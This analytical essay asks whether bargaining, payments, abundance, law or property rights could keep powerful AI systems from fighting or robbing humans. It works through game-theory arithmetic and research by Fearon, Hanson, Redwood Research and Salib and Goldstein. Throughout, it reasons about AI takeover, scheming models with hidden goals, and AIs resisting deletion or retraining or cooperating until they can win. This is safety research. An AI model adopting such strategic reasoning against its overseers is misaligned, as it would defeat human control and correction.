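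Suppose two rivals each hold half of a total of 1. If the total grows by 50 per cent and one of them takes 90 per cent of it, the other is left with 0.15, less than a third of what it had. If the total grows a thousandfold and one takes 90 per cent, the other still gets 100, or 200 times what it had. Almost any division would then make both far richer, and moving from half to nine-tenths would add little to what each already stood to gain. Trying to take more would also risk a conflict in which the greedy side could lose everything. Drexler concluded that each side does best by aiming for a division the others find reasonably fair. He pictured an outcome that is still unequal, in which billionaires build starships and the world's poor have orbital spacecraft.

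Drexler was thinking mainly of rival groups of humans. His argument applies to machines only if they also value the first part of a fortune much more than the rest.

### When would a machine accept half?

Consider a machine that would win a fight with probability 0.9. It can fight for the whole of a total R, getting nothing if it loses, or accept half of R in peace. Let its satisfaction from an amount x be

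u(x) = x / (x + 1),

which rises quickly at first and then levels off just below 1. Fighting is worth 0.9 × R/(R + 1) to the machine, and the deal is worth R/(R + 2).

| Total (R) | Fighting | Accepting half | Smallest share the machine would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 82% |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | nearly 1 | 0.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.90 | nearly 1 | 0.0009% |

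The deal becomes better than conflict once the total passes 8. The smallest share the machine would accept keeps falling after that, because 9 units satisfy it as much as a 90 per cent chance of owning everything.

By contrast, a machine that valued every unit equally, such as one that wanted as many paperclips as possible, would fight whether R was 1 or a million, because fighting would be worth 0.9R and the deal 0.5R. It would accept a deal only if it got at least 90 per cent of R.

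Drexler's own example lies between the two. His essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), which restates the argument, mostly uses logarithmic utility, where every doubling adds the same satisfaction. Drexler concedes in a footnote that, on this assumption, moving from 50 to 90 per cent of the total is worth as much after a thousandfold expansion as before it. But he argues that somebody with $100,000 a year cares much more about a rise to $200,000 than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million, and that people would judge the whole expansion from their present position. He adds that this works only if they face the expansion as a single decision instead of a long series of small ones. It is plausible that humans would judge the expansion this way, but a machine would not have to.

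A larger total can make peace more attractive when losing a conflict leaves the loser with a fixed amount. If the loser always keeps 1 unit, a machine with logarithmic utility prefers a guaranteed half of the total to a 90 per cent chance of winning all of it once the total exceeds 1,024 units. If the loser keeps a fixed fraction of the total, growth doesn't affect the choice.

Whether a machine prefers peace also depends on its odds of winning. If its satisfaction from x resources is x/(x + 1), a machine with a 0.99 probability of winning accepts half the total instead of fighting only when the total exceeds 98. At a probability of 0.99999, the threshold rises to about 100,000, and a machine certain to win never accepts. Abundance therefore favours peace most when the machine's satisfaction levels off and it has a real chance of losing.

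### Why fight if a deal would be better?

Even a machine that valued every unit equally might accept 90 per cent of the total to avoid the cost of a fight. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that some such deal normally exists. Set the stakes at 1, let p be the machine's chance of winning, and let c_m and c_h be what fighting would cost the machine and the humans. The machine expects p − c_m from a fight and the humans expect 1 − p − c_h, so both do better with any deal that gives the machine a share between

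p − c_m and p + c_h.

If one side's probability of victory, p, is 0.9 and fighting would lose each side the equivalent of 5 per cent of the stakes, both sides would prefer a settlement giving the first side between 85 and 95 per cent to fighting. The result assumes that the two sides recognise there is one true probability of victory, that neither likes gambling for its own sake, and that they can divide the stakes as finely as they need.

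A larger total doesn't necessarily make such a deal easier to find. In Fearon's example, two sides dispute $100, and each could pay $20 for an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is worth $30 to each side, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If the prize rises to $100,000 and the cost stays at $20, fighting is worth $49,980 to each side. The range of acceptable splits is still $40 wide, but that is now only 0.04% of the prize. If each side overrated its chance of winning by just 0.03 percentage points, no split would satisfy both.

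If the losses from fighting grew in proportion to the prize, the band would still run from 30 to 70 per cent of the prize. Drexler expects the losses to be large, and mentions global destruction. A war on Earth could certainly ruin chip plants and power stations, which make up most of the early period's resources. But most of the late period's resources are in space, and a war on Earth would not damage the Sun or other stars. A machine that valued all these resources equally might regard the destruction of Earth's industry as a small loss.

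Fearon also argued that one reason rational opponents might fail to reach a deal is private information. If both sides in the original example are sure they would win, each expects $80 from fighting, so no split of the $100 would satisfy both. They could share what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength, and an honest side may be unable to prove its strength safely. For example, a machine that had found a flaw in a power grid's software couldn't demonstrate it without giving engineers a chance to repair it.

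The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects this problem to be worse between humans and AIs than between states. AI abilities are hard to measure, a war would use new kinds of weapons, and the two sides might draw different conclusions from the same evidence. He restricts his analysis to AIs of roughly human-level power, because a vastly stronger AI would not need to bargain with humans.

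Goldstein adds that AIs and humans might find it hard to limit a war once it began. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities or civilians because both sides have them. An AI might have neither, and nothing equivalent to offer in exchange. He suggests giving AI systems some physical territory, partly so that both sides would have something similar to spare.

Another obstacle is a prize that nobody can divide, such as a throne. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing, because people can usually add money or other concessions to a deal, and Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate building contracts. A lottery with the same odds as a war would be better for both sides because it destroys nothing, but it works only if the loser accepts the result. Powell (2006) concludes that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. For instance, humans and machines could alternate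 control of a world government every ten years, but only if someone could make the machines hand it back.

### A rival that is getting stronger

Commitment problems are most serious when one side is gaining power. Suppose humans and a machine share an output of 100 a year for ten years. A war would cost each of them 100, and the winner would take all the remaining output. The machine would win a war in the first year with probability 0.2 and a war in any later year with probability 0.95.

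| | Humans expect | The machine expects |
|---|---|---|
| War in the first year | 0.8 × 1,000 − 100 = 700 | 0.2 × 1,000 − 100 = 100 |
| Peace, with a binding deal that gives humans 80 a year | 800 | 200 |
| Peace, with no binding deal | at most 100 | at least 900 |

Both sides prefer the binding deal to war, but if nobody can enforce it, the machine can demand everything from the second year on. War would then be worth 0.05 × 900 − 100 = −55 to the humans, so they would do better to give in. They would keep at most the first year's output, which gives them reason to attack while they are still likely to win.

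This case does not require the machine to be hostile or the humans to misread its motives. In Fearon's account, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it does not fear a later attack. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers of Europe from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

Growth can make the problem worse. Suppose annual output rises a thousandfold after the first year. War in the first year is now worth about 720,000 to the humans, and waiting is worth at most 45,000. The machine would gain by compensating the humans for their future weakness, but it has only 100 to offer in the first year.

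Humans with modest wants would have the same problem. If their yearly satisfaction were x/(x + 1), then, ignoring the costs of war, winning control in the first year would be worth about 0.8 a year to them. A later war would be worth only 0.05, which the machine could match by leaving them about a twentieth of a unit. A machine with modest wants might ask for less than it could get, but humans would have to know that its wants were modest and would stay modest before they gave up their chance to strike.

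If power shifted more slowly, the machine would have time to compensate humans. It can hand over at most 100 a year, so humans lose nothing by waiting as long as the value of fighting falls by no more than 100 a year. In the original case, that lets the machine's chance of winning rise from 0.2 to about 0.22 in the second year and 0.25 in the third. Goldstein recommends capping increases in AI capabilities for this reason. These figures suggest a strict cap would be needed, and a Singularity is close to the opposite of a gradual shift. Fearon notes that a rising power can also give away part of its new strength to avoid an attack. For example, a machine could let humans control some of its data centres, as long as it couldn't take them back. Some writers propose legal rights for AI systems as another way to make promises binding.

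The case also assumes that humans see the shift coming and can act together. A company earning a fortune from the machine might not want to stop it, and humans could also fight each other. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that a state close to building superintelligence could face a pre-emptive attack from its rivals, because it couldn't credibly promise to restrain itself once it had succeeded.

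Even a stable balance of power can fail to keep the peace if attacking first brings a large advantage. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning a war if both attack at once, and each loses the equivalent of a tenth of the stakes by fighting. If striking first raises a side's chance of winning to 0.65, each side expects 0.55 of the stakes from a surprise attack. No split can give both that much, so at least one always has a reason to attack. Fearon compares this with two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. He doubts that the advantage has often been large enough to cause a war by itself, even in 1914. Whether it would be larger between machines that can act in seconds depends on weapons that don't exist yet.

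### What happened in Colombia?

Evidence from human wars is mixed on whether better prospects reduce fighting. Dube and Vargas (2007), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, studied the civil war in Colombia, which exports coffee and oil. They used changes in world prices as something close to a natural experiment, comparing how violence changed in places that depended on coffee or oil with how it changed elsewhere.

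When coffee prices fell sharply in the late 1990s, violence rose most in the districts that grew the most coffee. When oil prices rose, violence increased in the oil region. So both a loss and a gain in income led to more fighting.

In a later draft, Dube and Vargas (2008) distinguish two mechanisms. The first, the opportunity cost effect, applies to coffee, which takes a lot of labour to grow, so lower prices mean lower wages. If a farm worker could earn 10 picking coffee and an armed group pays 8, he has no financial reason to join it, but he has one if the coffee wage falls to 6. The second, the rapacity effect, applies to oil, which takes little labour to produce. Higher oil prices raise wages less, but they increase local government revenue, which armed groups can then plunder or extort.

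Abundance could therefore raise or lower the risk of conflict, depending on who receives the income and how easy it is to steal. An automated economy looks more like oil than coffee, because much of its wealth would be in chip plants, power stations and land, which somebody could seize, and many people would earn little by working. Higher payments to those people would make fighting less attractive if they lost the payments by taking part. But if the money came from a treasury that a rebel group could capture, higher payments would also increase what the group could gain by fighting.

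The Colombian evidence applies much better to conflict among humans than to conflict between humans and machines, because falling wages don't lead machines to join militias. Fighting would have an opportunity cost for a machine too, but nobody has data on how that affects its choices. Colombia was also already in a civil war, so the study covers the war's intensity and not how wars begin. Studies that compare whole countries have given less consistent results, especially for oil and minerals.

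Drexler's argument concerns an expansion so large that a modest share satisfies nearly everybody, whereas Colombia's oil boom raised local revenues without making everyone there rich. The oil result therefore doesn't refute his argument, but it gives reason to doubt that extra wealth brings peace before wealth reaches that level.

### Could humans buy peace cheaply?

If a machine's wants determine whether it prefers a deal, developers could try to build machines whose wants level off early. *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, by Anna Salamon, presented an earlier version of this idea that she credited mostly to Carl Shulman, in which an AI confined to a box considers whether to escape. Recent work has developed the idea into detailed proposals.

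Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) suggests training AIs to be cautious about resources, so that they prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100. If such an AI turned out to have goals its developers hadn't intended, they could pay it not to rebel. The paper recommends aiming for the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−aw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and a measures its caution. With a at 0.01, the AI gets nearly all the satisfaction it can from a few hundred dollars, and owning the universe would add almost nothing. The payment it needs depends on how likely it thinks each side is to succeed or keep its word:

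| Chance that a rebellion would succeed | Chance that humans would pay as promised | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | $394 |
| 50% | 90% | about $81 |
| 95% | 99% | about $321 |
| 99% | 95% | no payment is enough |

The first row is the paper's own example and comes to about 10 cents a day. An AI that valued every dollar equally would want almost the whole universe for the same promise. Small payments are also more credible, because the AI would know that humans could afford them.

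However, no sum is large enough once the AI thinks a successful rebellion is more likely than payment. Forethought accepts this and proposes deals with earlier, less powerful AIs, which could reveal their real goals and help with safety research. But an AI that expects to become more powerful might take the payments and rebel later, which is the problem of shifting power again. The proposal also depends on a kind of training that nobody has yet shown to work in powerful systems. The paper considers this training promising because a wide range of attitudes to risk would be suitable. Even an AI 10,000 times less cautious than the one in the table would need only $3.94 million in the first case.

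Even without special training, some AIs might have wants that are cheap to satisfy. Redwood Research describes how developers could find out by offering an AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and, say, a 99 per cent chance of whatever inexpensive thing it wanted most. By adjusting the payment until the AI was indifferent, they would learn how much it took to satisfy it. They would then pay the AI that amount as long as they didn't catch it undermining their control.

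When the post tested a version of this on Claude 4.6 Opus, the model generally denied having such preferences. In one of two trials it refused to choose. In the other it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, with another $5 for completing the task. Two trials are very weak evidence of what the model wants, and an AI with unwelcome preferences might also deny them.

Redwood Research identifies three ways the method could fail. The AI might also have wants that are hard to satisfy, it might be very confident that it could take over, or it might not believe that developers would keep giving it what they promised. Satisfying the easy wants could even do harm by leaving the AI to act mainly on the hard ones, much as well-fed opponents of a government have more time to organise a rebellion.

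*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes the stronger objection that an AI with many satisfiable wants still has a use for more resources if even one other want is insatiable. Yudkowsky also raised this objection when discussing whether an AI would spare Earth.

That is true, but an insatiable agent can still prefer a deal. Suppose an AI gets 99 per cent of its possible satisfaction from things humans can easily provide, and the other 1 per cent only from controlling everything. If a failed rebellion would leave it with neither, rebelling is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 99 per cent. The objection is decisive for an AI that can take over at no risk, or whose insatiable want matters far more to it than its other wants. Competition could also favour machines that are harder to satisfy,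 as it favours the thrifty owners in Trammell's comparison.

A deal with an early AI might be useful even if it couldn't restrain later ones. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a hypothetical model with hidden goals, CoCo-Q, that never finds a good enough opportunity to take over, so its developers never discover its goals. They later deploy a more capable successor, which leads to a takeover. If they had paid CoCo-Q to admit its goals, they might have treated the successor more carefully. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* calls such offers a third line of defence, for when developers have failed both to give an AI the right goals and to monitor it reliably.

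### Would a predator let humans keep producing?

Payments and shares assume that humans can make a fight risky. The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, starts from a machine that cares nothing for humans and becomes steadily harder for them to resist. It wants zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. He argues that the machine may still gain by letting them keep producing it:

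| Humans' position | What restrains the machine | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft at an acceptable cost | Fear of punishment | Buys the zinc |
| They can't punish it, but can move to a rival machine | Loss of future output | Takes only part |
| They can neither punish it nor leave | Loss of future output | Taxes them |
| The machine has only one chance to deal with them | They produce almost nothing until paid | Pays in advance |

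The third case draws on the economist Mancur Olson's theory of autocrats. A ruler who expects to stay has a stake in what his subjects will produce next year, so he takes less than everything. Let S be what the machine gets by taking all the zinc now, s what it can take each year afterwards from people who have lost their reason to produce, and T what it could collect each year as tax. If it values a unit next year at δ units today, taxing is at least as good as stealing when

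δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, taxing is at least as good for the machine as stealing when δ is at least two-thirds. If δ is 0.9, the machine expects 400 from taxing and 190 from stealing. If δ is 0.5, it expects 80 from taxing and 110 from stealing, so it steals.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it doesn't have to die. But in the early period, fast growth could make even a patient machine act impatiently. If it can double its resources every year by investing them, a unit today is worth two units next year, so its discount factor δ is 0.5. It would then do better to take everything and invest it, unless human output grew about as fast as its own.

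The model also assumes that the machine gets less once it has ruined its human producers. If it could put its own robots in the mines and collect 60 a year, s would be larger than T, and stealing would be better however patient the machine was. Thompson appeals to comparative advantage, but Yudkowsky's objection applies, since the land, energy and zinc that humans used could be worth more to the machine than anything they produced.

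The last case in the table resembles the trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa that the economist Peter Leeson has studied. The machine can't steal goods that don't exist yet, so humans can limit production to what they need to live on until the machine pays for more. If the machine gains 50 from trading and 20 from ignoring humans, it will pay in advance as long as it values later goods at least 40 per cent as much as goods today. This lets humans bargain without any power to punish, but only while the machine wants something they can still refuse to make.

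Thompson concludes that a machine would steal without restraint only if humans can't punish it, they can't leave, and it is impatient. Cheap robots could provide another route to the same outcome by removing the machine's interest in human output. Thompson also counts a machine that enslaves people as restrained if it keeps them healthy and educated enough to work, so humans could avoid unrestrained theft and still lose their freedom.

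## Would property and law still protect humans?

Humans who could neither defeat the machines nor make anything they wanted might still be safe if the machines obeyed a law that protected everyone's property. Retired people already live this way. Most earn little or nothing, and the young could easily overpower them, yet they keep their homes and pensions. Robin Hanson thinks humans could retire among machines on similar terms. David Chalmers doubts it, and they have argued about it since 2010.

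### Retiring among machines

Chalmers wrote that powerful machines with the wrong values would be a disaster by human standards, even if they were only indifferent to human life. Hanson replied in an April 2010 blog post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, that people worry about foreigners in the same way. He listed three reasons for the worry: an inherited fear of strangers, the chance that richer newcomers will outbid us for things such as sea views, and war or theft. He thought the fear of strangers was out of date, because trade, contracts and treaties already keep the peace between people with different values. Being outbid, he argued, need not threaten anyone's survival, since modest savings could support many descendants as long as property was secure. He thought preventing war and theft depended more on institutions than on shared values.

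In *Prefer Law to Values*, Robin Hanson compared humans living among vastly more capable machines to someone choosing a country to retire to. The retiree would look for low prices and safety from thieves, and would care much less about how the locals answered a survey of their values. Hanson argued that if the machines used the same law among themselves as they used with humans, a modest income would buy a comfortable life in a very rich universe.

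Hanson concluded his 2012 commentary on Chalmers's paper by recommending "strong legal enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts" (he also posted this conclusion on his blog as *Chalmers Reply #2*). People would save for the years when they could no longer compete, and could pay later generations to keep old loyalties. For example, someone could leave a fund that paid machines every year for as long as they looked after a forest. Hanson expected our descendants to hesitate before breaking such contracts, because other contracts might then break down too. He thought this approach was easier and safer than Chalmers's ideal of proving that machines had good values and would pass them on to every machine they built.

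Chalmers answered that machines would be far more powerful than humans, whereas young people are not far more powerful than old ones. The machines might therefore gain more by ignoring humans than humans could offer them, and might have little reason to respect human law. He added that even machines with fairly human motives might not respect it, as encounters between indigenous and invading societies tend to show. He concluded that Hanson's contracts would work only if the machines' values fell within a suitable range, so people would still have to worry about values.

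Hanson replied in *When Is “Soon”?* that Chalmers, in expecting an enormous gap in power, was assuming without saying so that one machine in a basement would suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Such a gap makes less sense if civilisation simply speeds up, so that the next 300 years bring as much change as the last 100,000. Each generation would then deal mainly with the next, which would be only somewhat more powerful. Generations far apart have always differed enormously in power, but conflicts between generations stayed manageable because overlapping ones were roughly equal.

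However, humans would live alongside machines many generations ahead of them. If a new generation of machines arrived every year, each twice as capable as the last, someone who lived another 40 years would be among machines about a trillion times as capable as the first. Hanson anticipated this problem. He imagined a slow-growing world that preserved a few people from each generation in plastic and revived them over the next thousand generations, and asked why their presence should suddenly make conflict unmanageable. It probably wouldn't, but those people would be safe only because their hosts chose to protect them. Comparable power between neighbouring generations of machines would protect humans only if each generation had a reason to respect the rights of all the owners it had overtaken, including the least capable.

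Another objection is that even if law could keep the peace, humans could do better. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* compares what someone gains by trading with the world economy with what she would gain if that economy's "most heartfelt wish" were to please her. The second is clearly worth far more, but it is also much harder to arrange. People who tried and failed would be glad to have a law that the machines had some other reason to obey.

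### How far ahead would the leader be?

Hanson and Chalmers disagree mostly about one premise, which is whether change would be so fast and uneven that one system, or one small group, could ignore all the others. Hanson rightly says that speed alone doesn't settle this. If capability doubles every D months and the second-best system is L months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/D).

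| Lag behind the leader | Doubling every year | Doubling every month | Doubling every half-month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 months | 1.19 | 8 | 64 |
| 6 months | 1.41 | 64 | 4,096 |

A three-month lag hardly matters in the first column but could decide a war in the last. If rivals also learned to copy the leader faster, cutting the lag to four days, the lead in the last column would fall to about 1.2. The size of the lead therefore depends on the ratio of catch-up time to doubling time.

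So far, the leading AI companies have stayed close in performance, which counts against the idea that one company always gets far ahead. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* describes a public ranking in which users compare answers from two models without knowing which is which. In about a year, the gap between the scores of the best and tenth-best models fell from 11.9 to 5.4 per cent. The smaller gap means that users preferred the best model to the tenth-best about 60 per cent of the time.

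The ranking is much weaker evidence about a Singularity. It covers only models that companies had chosen to release, and a company that used its best model to build the next might keep that model to itself. Human researchers still did most of the work at the time, and they change employers, publish papers and copy one another's methods. Ideas might spread much less if a machine did its own research. Close competition between machines also makes a single ruler less likely, but it does not measure the gap between machines and humans.

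### Would machines need humans inside their law?

If the change were even enough to leave many machines with similar power, they might respect human property. Hanson explained why in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, which quotes his 1994 essay on uploads. Short people could kill all the tall people tonight, he wrote, but then all the blond people might be next. Organising the attack would take a lot of resources, the victims would hear of it and suggest other victims, and everybody who took part would then live in a world where such attacks were easier. Most societies therefore leave their retirees and idle rich alone. In episode *48* of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI safety, Guive Assadi similarly argued that AIs would not kill or rob humans because doing so would undermine a property system that was extremely valuable to the AIs themselves.

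A little arithmetic shows when this would work. Suppose humans own a fraction h of all wealth, and many equally rich machines could seize it and share it out. Each machine puts the chance that it will later become a victim itself, and lose everything, at q. Before the theft the machines own 1 − h between them, and afterwards they expect to keep 1 − q. If the theft itself costs nothing, it pays only when

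q < h.

If humans owned 90 per cent of everything, each machine would gain from the theft even at an 89 per cent risk of being robbed later. If humans owned a billionth, a risk of two in a billion would be enough to deter it. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest once humans own only a tiny share and weakest in the early period, when they own nearly everything, although humans would also be better able to defend their property then.

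The argument also works only if q is above zero. Katja Grace, in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, was sceptical at first but came to accept much of Hanson's view. She reasoned that anyone plotting to rob a minority has to recruit a majority without being reported, which would be as hard for machines as for people. But she noticed that recruiting is easier when there is a clear line between the victims and everyone else, because each plotter can guess that the others will take the same side, and the theft has an obvious place to stop. If machines could agree to rob humans and nobody else, q would be close to zero and they would risk very little.

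Grace therefore thought humans would be safer among a wide range of robots and human-robot mixtures, with trade and friendship across every boundary. Hanson likewise wants humans and machines to live intermingled under the same institutions. Korinek and Stiglitz's proposal to reserve land for humans conflicts with this. It would protect people from rising rents, but it would also separate humans from machines in the way Grace warns about. Anyone who wanted to rob humans could identify reserved land much more easily than human shareholdings scattered through companies that machines also own.

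AIs might also build a legal system that never included humans. Goldstein describes how AIs could pool money, punish members that broke their rules and pay for a police force to protect ordinary AI systems. If this legal system enforced contracts between AIs, they would have the benefits of law without human courts or owners.

Grace also questioned whether law is what protects weak people today. Most people wouldn't rob a pensioner even if they could do it safely, partly out of sympathy and partly because nearly everyone who pays for pensions expects to grow old. A machine will never become human, but it might expect newer machines to overtake it. It would then have its own reason to protect owners who can no longer compete, unless it could keep upgrading itself.

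Even machines that never stole could use the law to harm humans. A reader of *Chalmers Reply #2* imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the air because it corrodes metal. They would compensate everyone alive who needed oxygen and charge newcomers the market price. The reader asked on what grounds 10 billion humans could object. The same reader pointed out that a burst of inflation could wipe out human savings. People who owned land or shares would escape most of that loss, but their property wouldn't protect them from the removal of oxygen.

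### What happened to weak owners in the past?

Many societies have kept strict property law among themselves while taking land from others. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the US Supreme Court decided between two sets of settlers who claimed the same land. One side had bought it from the Illinois and Piankeshaw peoples in the 1770s, and the other had acquired it from the federal government. The court ruled for the second, holding that Native Americans could occupy their land but that only the government could acquire it from them. The ruling made ownership among settlers more certain by denying Native Americans full ownership.

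Later dispossession also happened through courts and land offices. An 1887 law divided much of the tribes' common land into private plots and opened the "surplus" to settlers. By 1934, Native American holdings had fallen from about 138 million acres to about 48 million. In Tasmania, where British settlement began in 1803, war and disease reduced several thousand Aboriginal people to a few hundred in about thirty years, while the settlers' land grants remained valid. Tasmania, which also came up in the AXRP episode, is a hard case for the theory because the settlers never had to fear that the same would happen to them.

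Hanson could answer that these peoples lived apart from the settlers, but well-integrated groups have lost their property too. Under English common law, a wife's earnings and movable goods generally belonged to her husband until Parliament changed the rules in 1870 and 1882. Few groups could be more closely integrated with their rulers than wives, yet the arrangement lasted for centuries without threatening men's property. Germany's half a million Jews were well integrated in 1933. In the following years the government took their businesses and homes, largely by decree, while its courts kept enforcing contracts between other Germans.

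The Portuguese Inquisition comes closer to what Hanson describes. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) quotes the historian Pieter Emmer on inquisitors who targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and spent the money they seized on finding more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant, since they couldn't collect debts from anyone the Inquisition had imprisoned. Robbing one group damaged everyone's trade, but the inquisitors continued because they received the money and other people bore the loss.

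Stronger people also leave many weak owners alone. American courts enforce contracts for foreign companies and for immigrants who cannot vote in federal elections. Salib and Goldstein point out that few governments tax such owners so heavily that their rights become worthless, because those governments would lose the benefits of dealing with the owners. Through a state fund, fewer than six million Norwegians own about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, many of them in countries that could easily defeat Norway. If one of those countries seized the fund's shares, other foreign investors would worry about their own, much as Hanson says. But governments can limit that worry by making clear which owners are at risk. When Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine, most other foreign owners left their money where it was.

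Hanson's claim is too strong as he states it. Machines might well need property law among themselves, but people have often had such law and excluded others from it, as settlers did when they took land. This record is less discouraging for the late period. The land made up most of the wealth within the settlers' reach, so h was large in the condition above, and q was close to zero. Robbing humans who owned a billionth of everything would be much less worthwhile, provided that the machines weren't sure where the robbery would stop.

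### Giving machines property of their own

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages it, as companies already can. The systems would then have something to lose. The proposal is meant to keep humans safe and doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious.

Under present law an AI is property. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals would prefer one that shares 80 per cent, so it has good reason to delete or retrain the first. The AI can foresee this and has reason to resist. If it did, the police or the army would help the company. The company gets most of the benefit of switching the AI off, but anyone could be harmed if the AI retaliates.

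Salib and Goldstein describe this as a game in which humans and AIs each choose whether to attack. An attack is an attempt to permanently disable the other side.

| | Neither attacks | Only one attacks | Both attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs without rights | 3,000 each | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 1,000 each |
| AIs with contract and property rights | more than 5,000 each | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 1,000 each |

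In the first row, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side doesn't attack, and 1,000 instead of nothing if it does. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000. Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, because it already expects to be deleted. A legal right not to be switched off would take as much from humans as it gave the AI, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it. A contract not to attack wouldn't work either, because if one side broke it and won, there would be no court left to hear the case.

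However, a court can enforce small contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time, then make more deals. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from a successful surprise attack. The AI also needs property rights, or its owner could confiscate what it earned. And it needs the right to sue for damage, because otherwise an offer from a human might amount to a threat.

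In a separate essay, *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi gives the example of a machine that wants only paperclips. It could work, invest and spend its income on paperclips, and a revolution would put its savings at risk. It might still prefer to own everything. Many rich people might prefer that too, but most of them don't start revolutions.

Rights do not make peace the only stable result. In the second row, attacking is still the better choice for a side that expects to be attacked. If each side must choose at the start, and peaceful trade is worth V in total, trading is better only if the chance that the other side will also trade is above

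1,000 / (V − 4,000).

If V, the value of trade, is 5,001, each side must be 99.9 per cent sure that the other will cooperate. The required confidence falls to 50 per cent when V is 6,000 and to about 17 per cent when it is 10,000. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to become enormously valuable, which would make mistrust much less dangerous. They also think that granting AIs the rights would itself signal that humans intend to cooperate.

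They treat impatience as a minor complication that would only require more rounds. But if each round is worth a fraction δ of the one before, the total can never exceed 3/(1 − δ), which is above 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one round a day, trade is worth about 10,400 to a machine that discounts the future by 10 per cent a year. If the economy doubles every year, so that a unit next year is worth half a unit now, trade is worth only about 1,600 and the machine would do better to attack. The payoffs are illustrative, and trade might grow with the economy or happen millions of times a day. Still, fast growth weakens the proposal unless what humans can offer grows too.

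Salib and Goldstein accept that the scheme depends on humans having something to offer. They argue that an AI short of chips could gain by hiring people to look after its servers, since people don't need chips to live. An AI short of energy would do better to take the power stations and, in their words, "let humans starve in the dark". They suggest that a very capable AI might build fusion reactors and then be short of chips again. That could happen in the early period, but in the late period machines and humans would compete for energy.

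They cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded with each other in the past have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. This is good evidence about groups that still have something to sell each other, but after the Singularity humans may have nothing to sell.

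The most serious objection is that rights could help an AI become unbeatable. It might cooperate while weak, buy computers and weapons with its earnings, and attack once it was sure to win. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights an AI of moderate power would attack anyway, so rights would at worst delay the war. This follows from their model, but only because they put every AI that humans could control in a separate class, for which they think rights would make little difference. Nobody can sort real systems so neatly, and giving rights to one that would otherwise have stayed under control could create a danger.

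To limit that danger, they would attach duties to the rights and deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their abilities secret. These limits would also slow the shift in power that, in Fearon's account of war, makes promises hard to keep. But a Singularity depends on AIs improving themselves, so limits strict enough to make the proposal safe would prevent or stop it. The proposal is much more useful for the years before machines become superintelligent than for the centuries afterwards.

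### Who would own what nobody owns yet?

Perfect enforcement of property law would protect only what people already own, almost all of which is on Earth. Most of the resources of the late period have no owner today. If machines respected every existing human property right and took everything else, humans would keep Earth, and the machines or their owners would have the rest of the Sun's output.

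The main law governing outer space is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 states have joined. Under its second article, outer space is "not subject to national appropriation" by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. States must authorise and supervise what their companies do there. Whoever launches an object still owns it in space. A state can leave the treaty by giving one year's notice, and an economy of robot factories might double in that time.

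The treaty is unclear on whether people may own the resources they extract. In 2015 the United States passed a law allowing its citizens and companies to own and sell resources they extract from asteroids and other celestial bodies, though it claimed no sovereignty over the bodies themselves. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, a set of principles for space exploration that more than 50 states have signed since 2020, also treat extraction as compatible with the treaty. The Moon Agreement of 1979 instead calls the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, but fewer than 20 states belong to it, not including the United States, Russia or China.

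These laws make sense for a company that mines a few tonnes of ice, but they work badly for machines that could take a whole planet apart. Under the American rule, a company that dug up all of Mercury might own every tonne of it, even though nobody can own Mercury itself. Sunlight is harder still, because a company would own the collectors it launched, but no treaty plainly gives Earth a right to the light they block. English law can protect the light to a window that has received it for twenty years, but it has no similar rule for a planet.

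As long as AI systems are property, any resources they extract belong to their owners. Under Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs property rights, the AIs could own some of those resources. If lawmakers granted these rights before settling who may claim resources in space, they might be deciding who gets most of the solar system.

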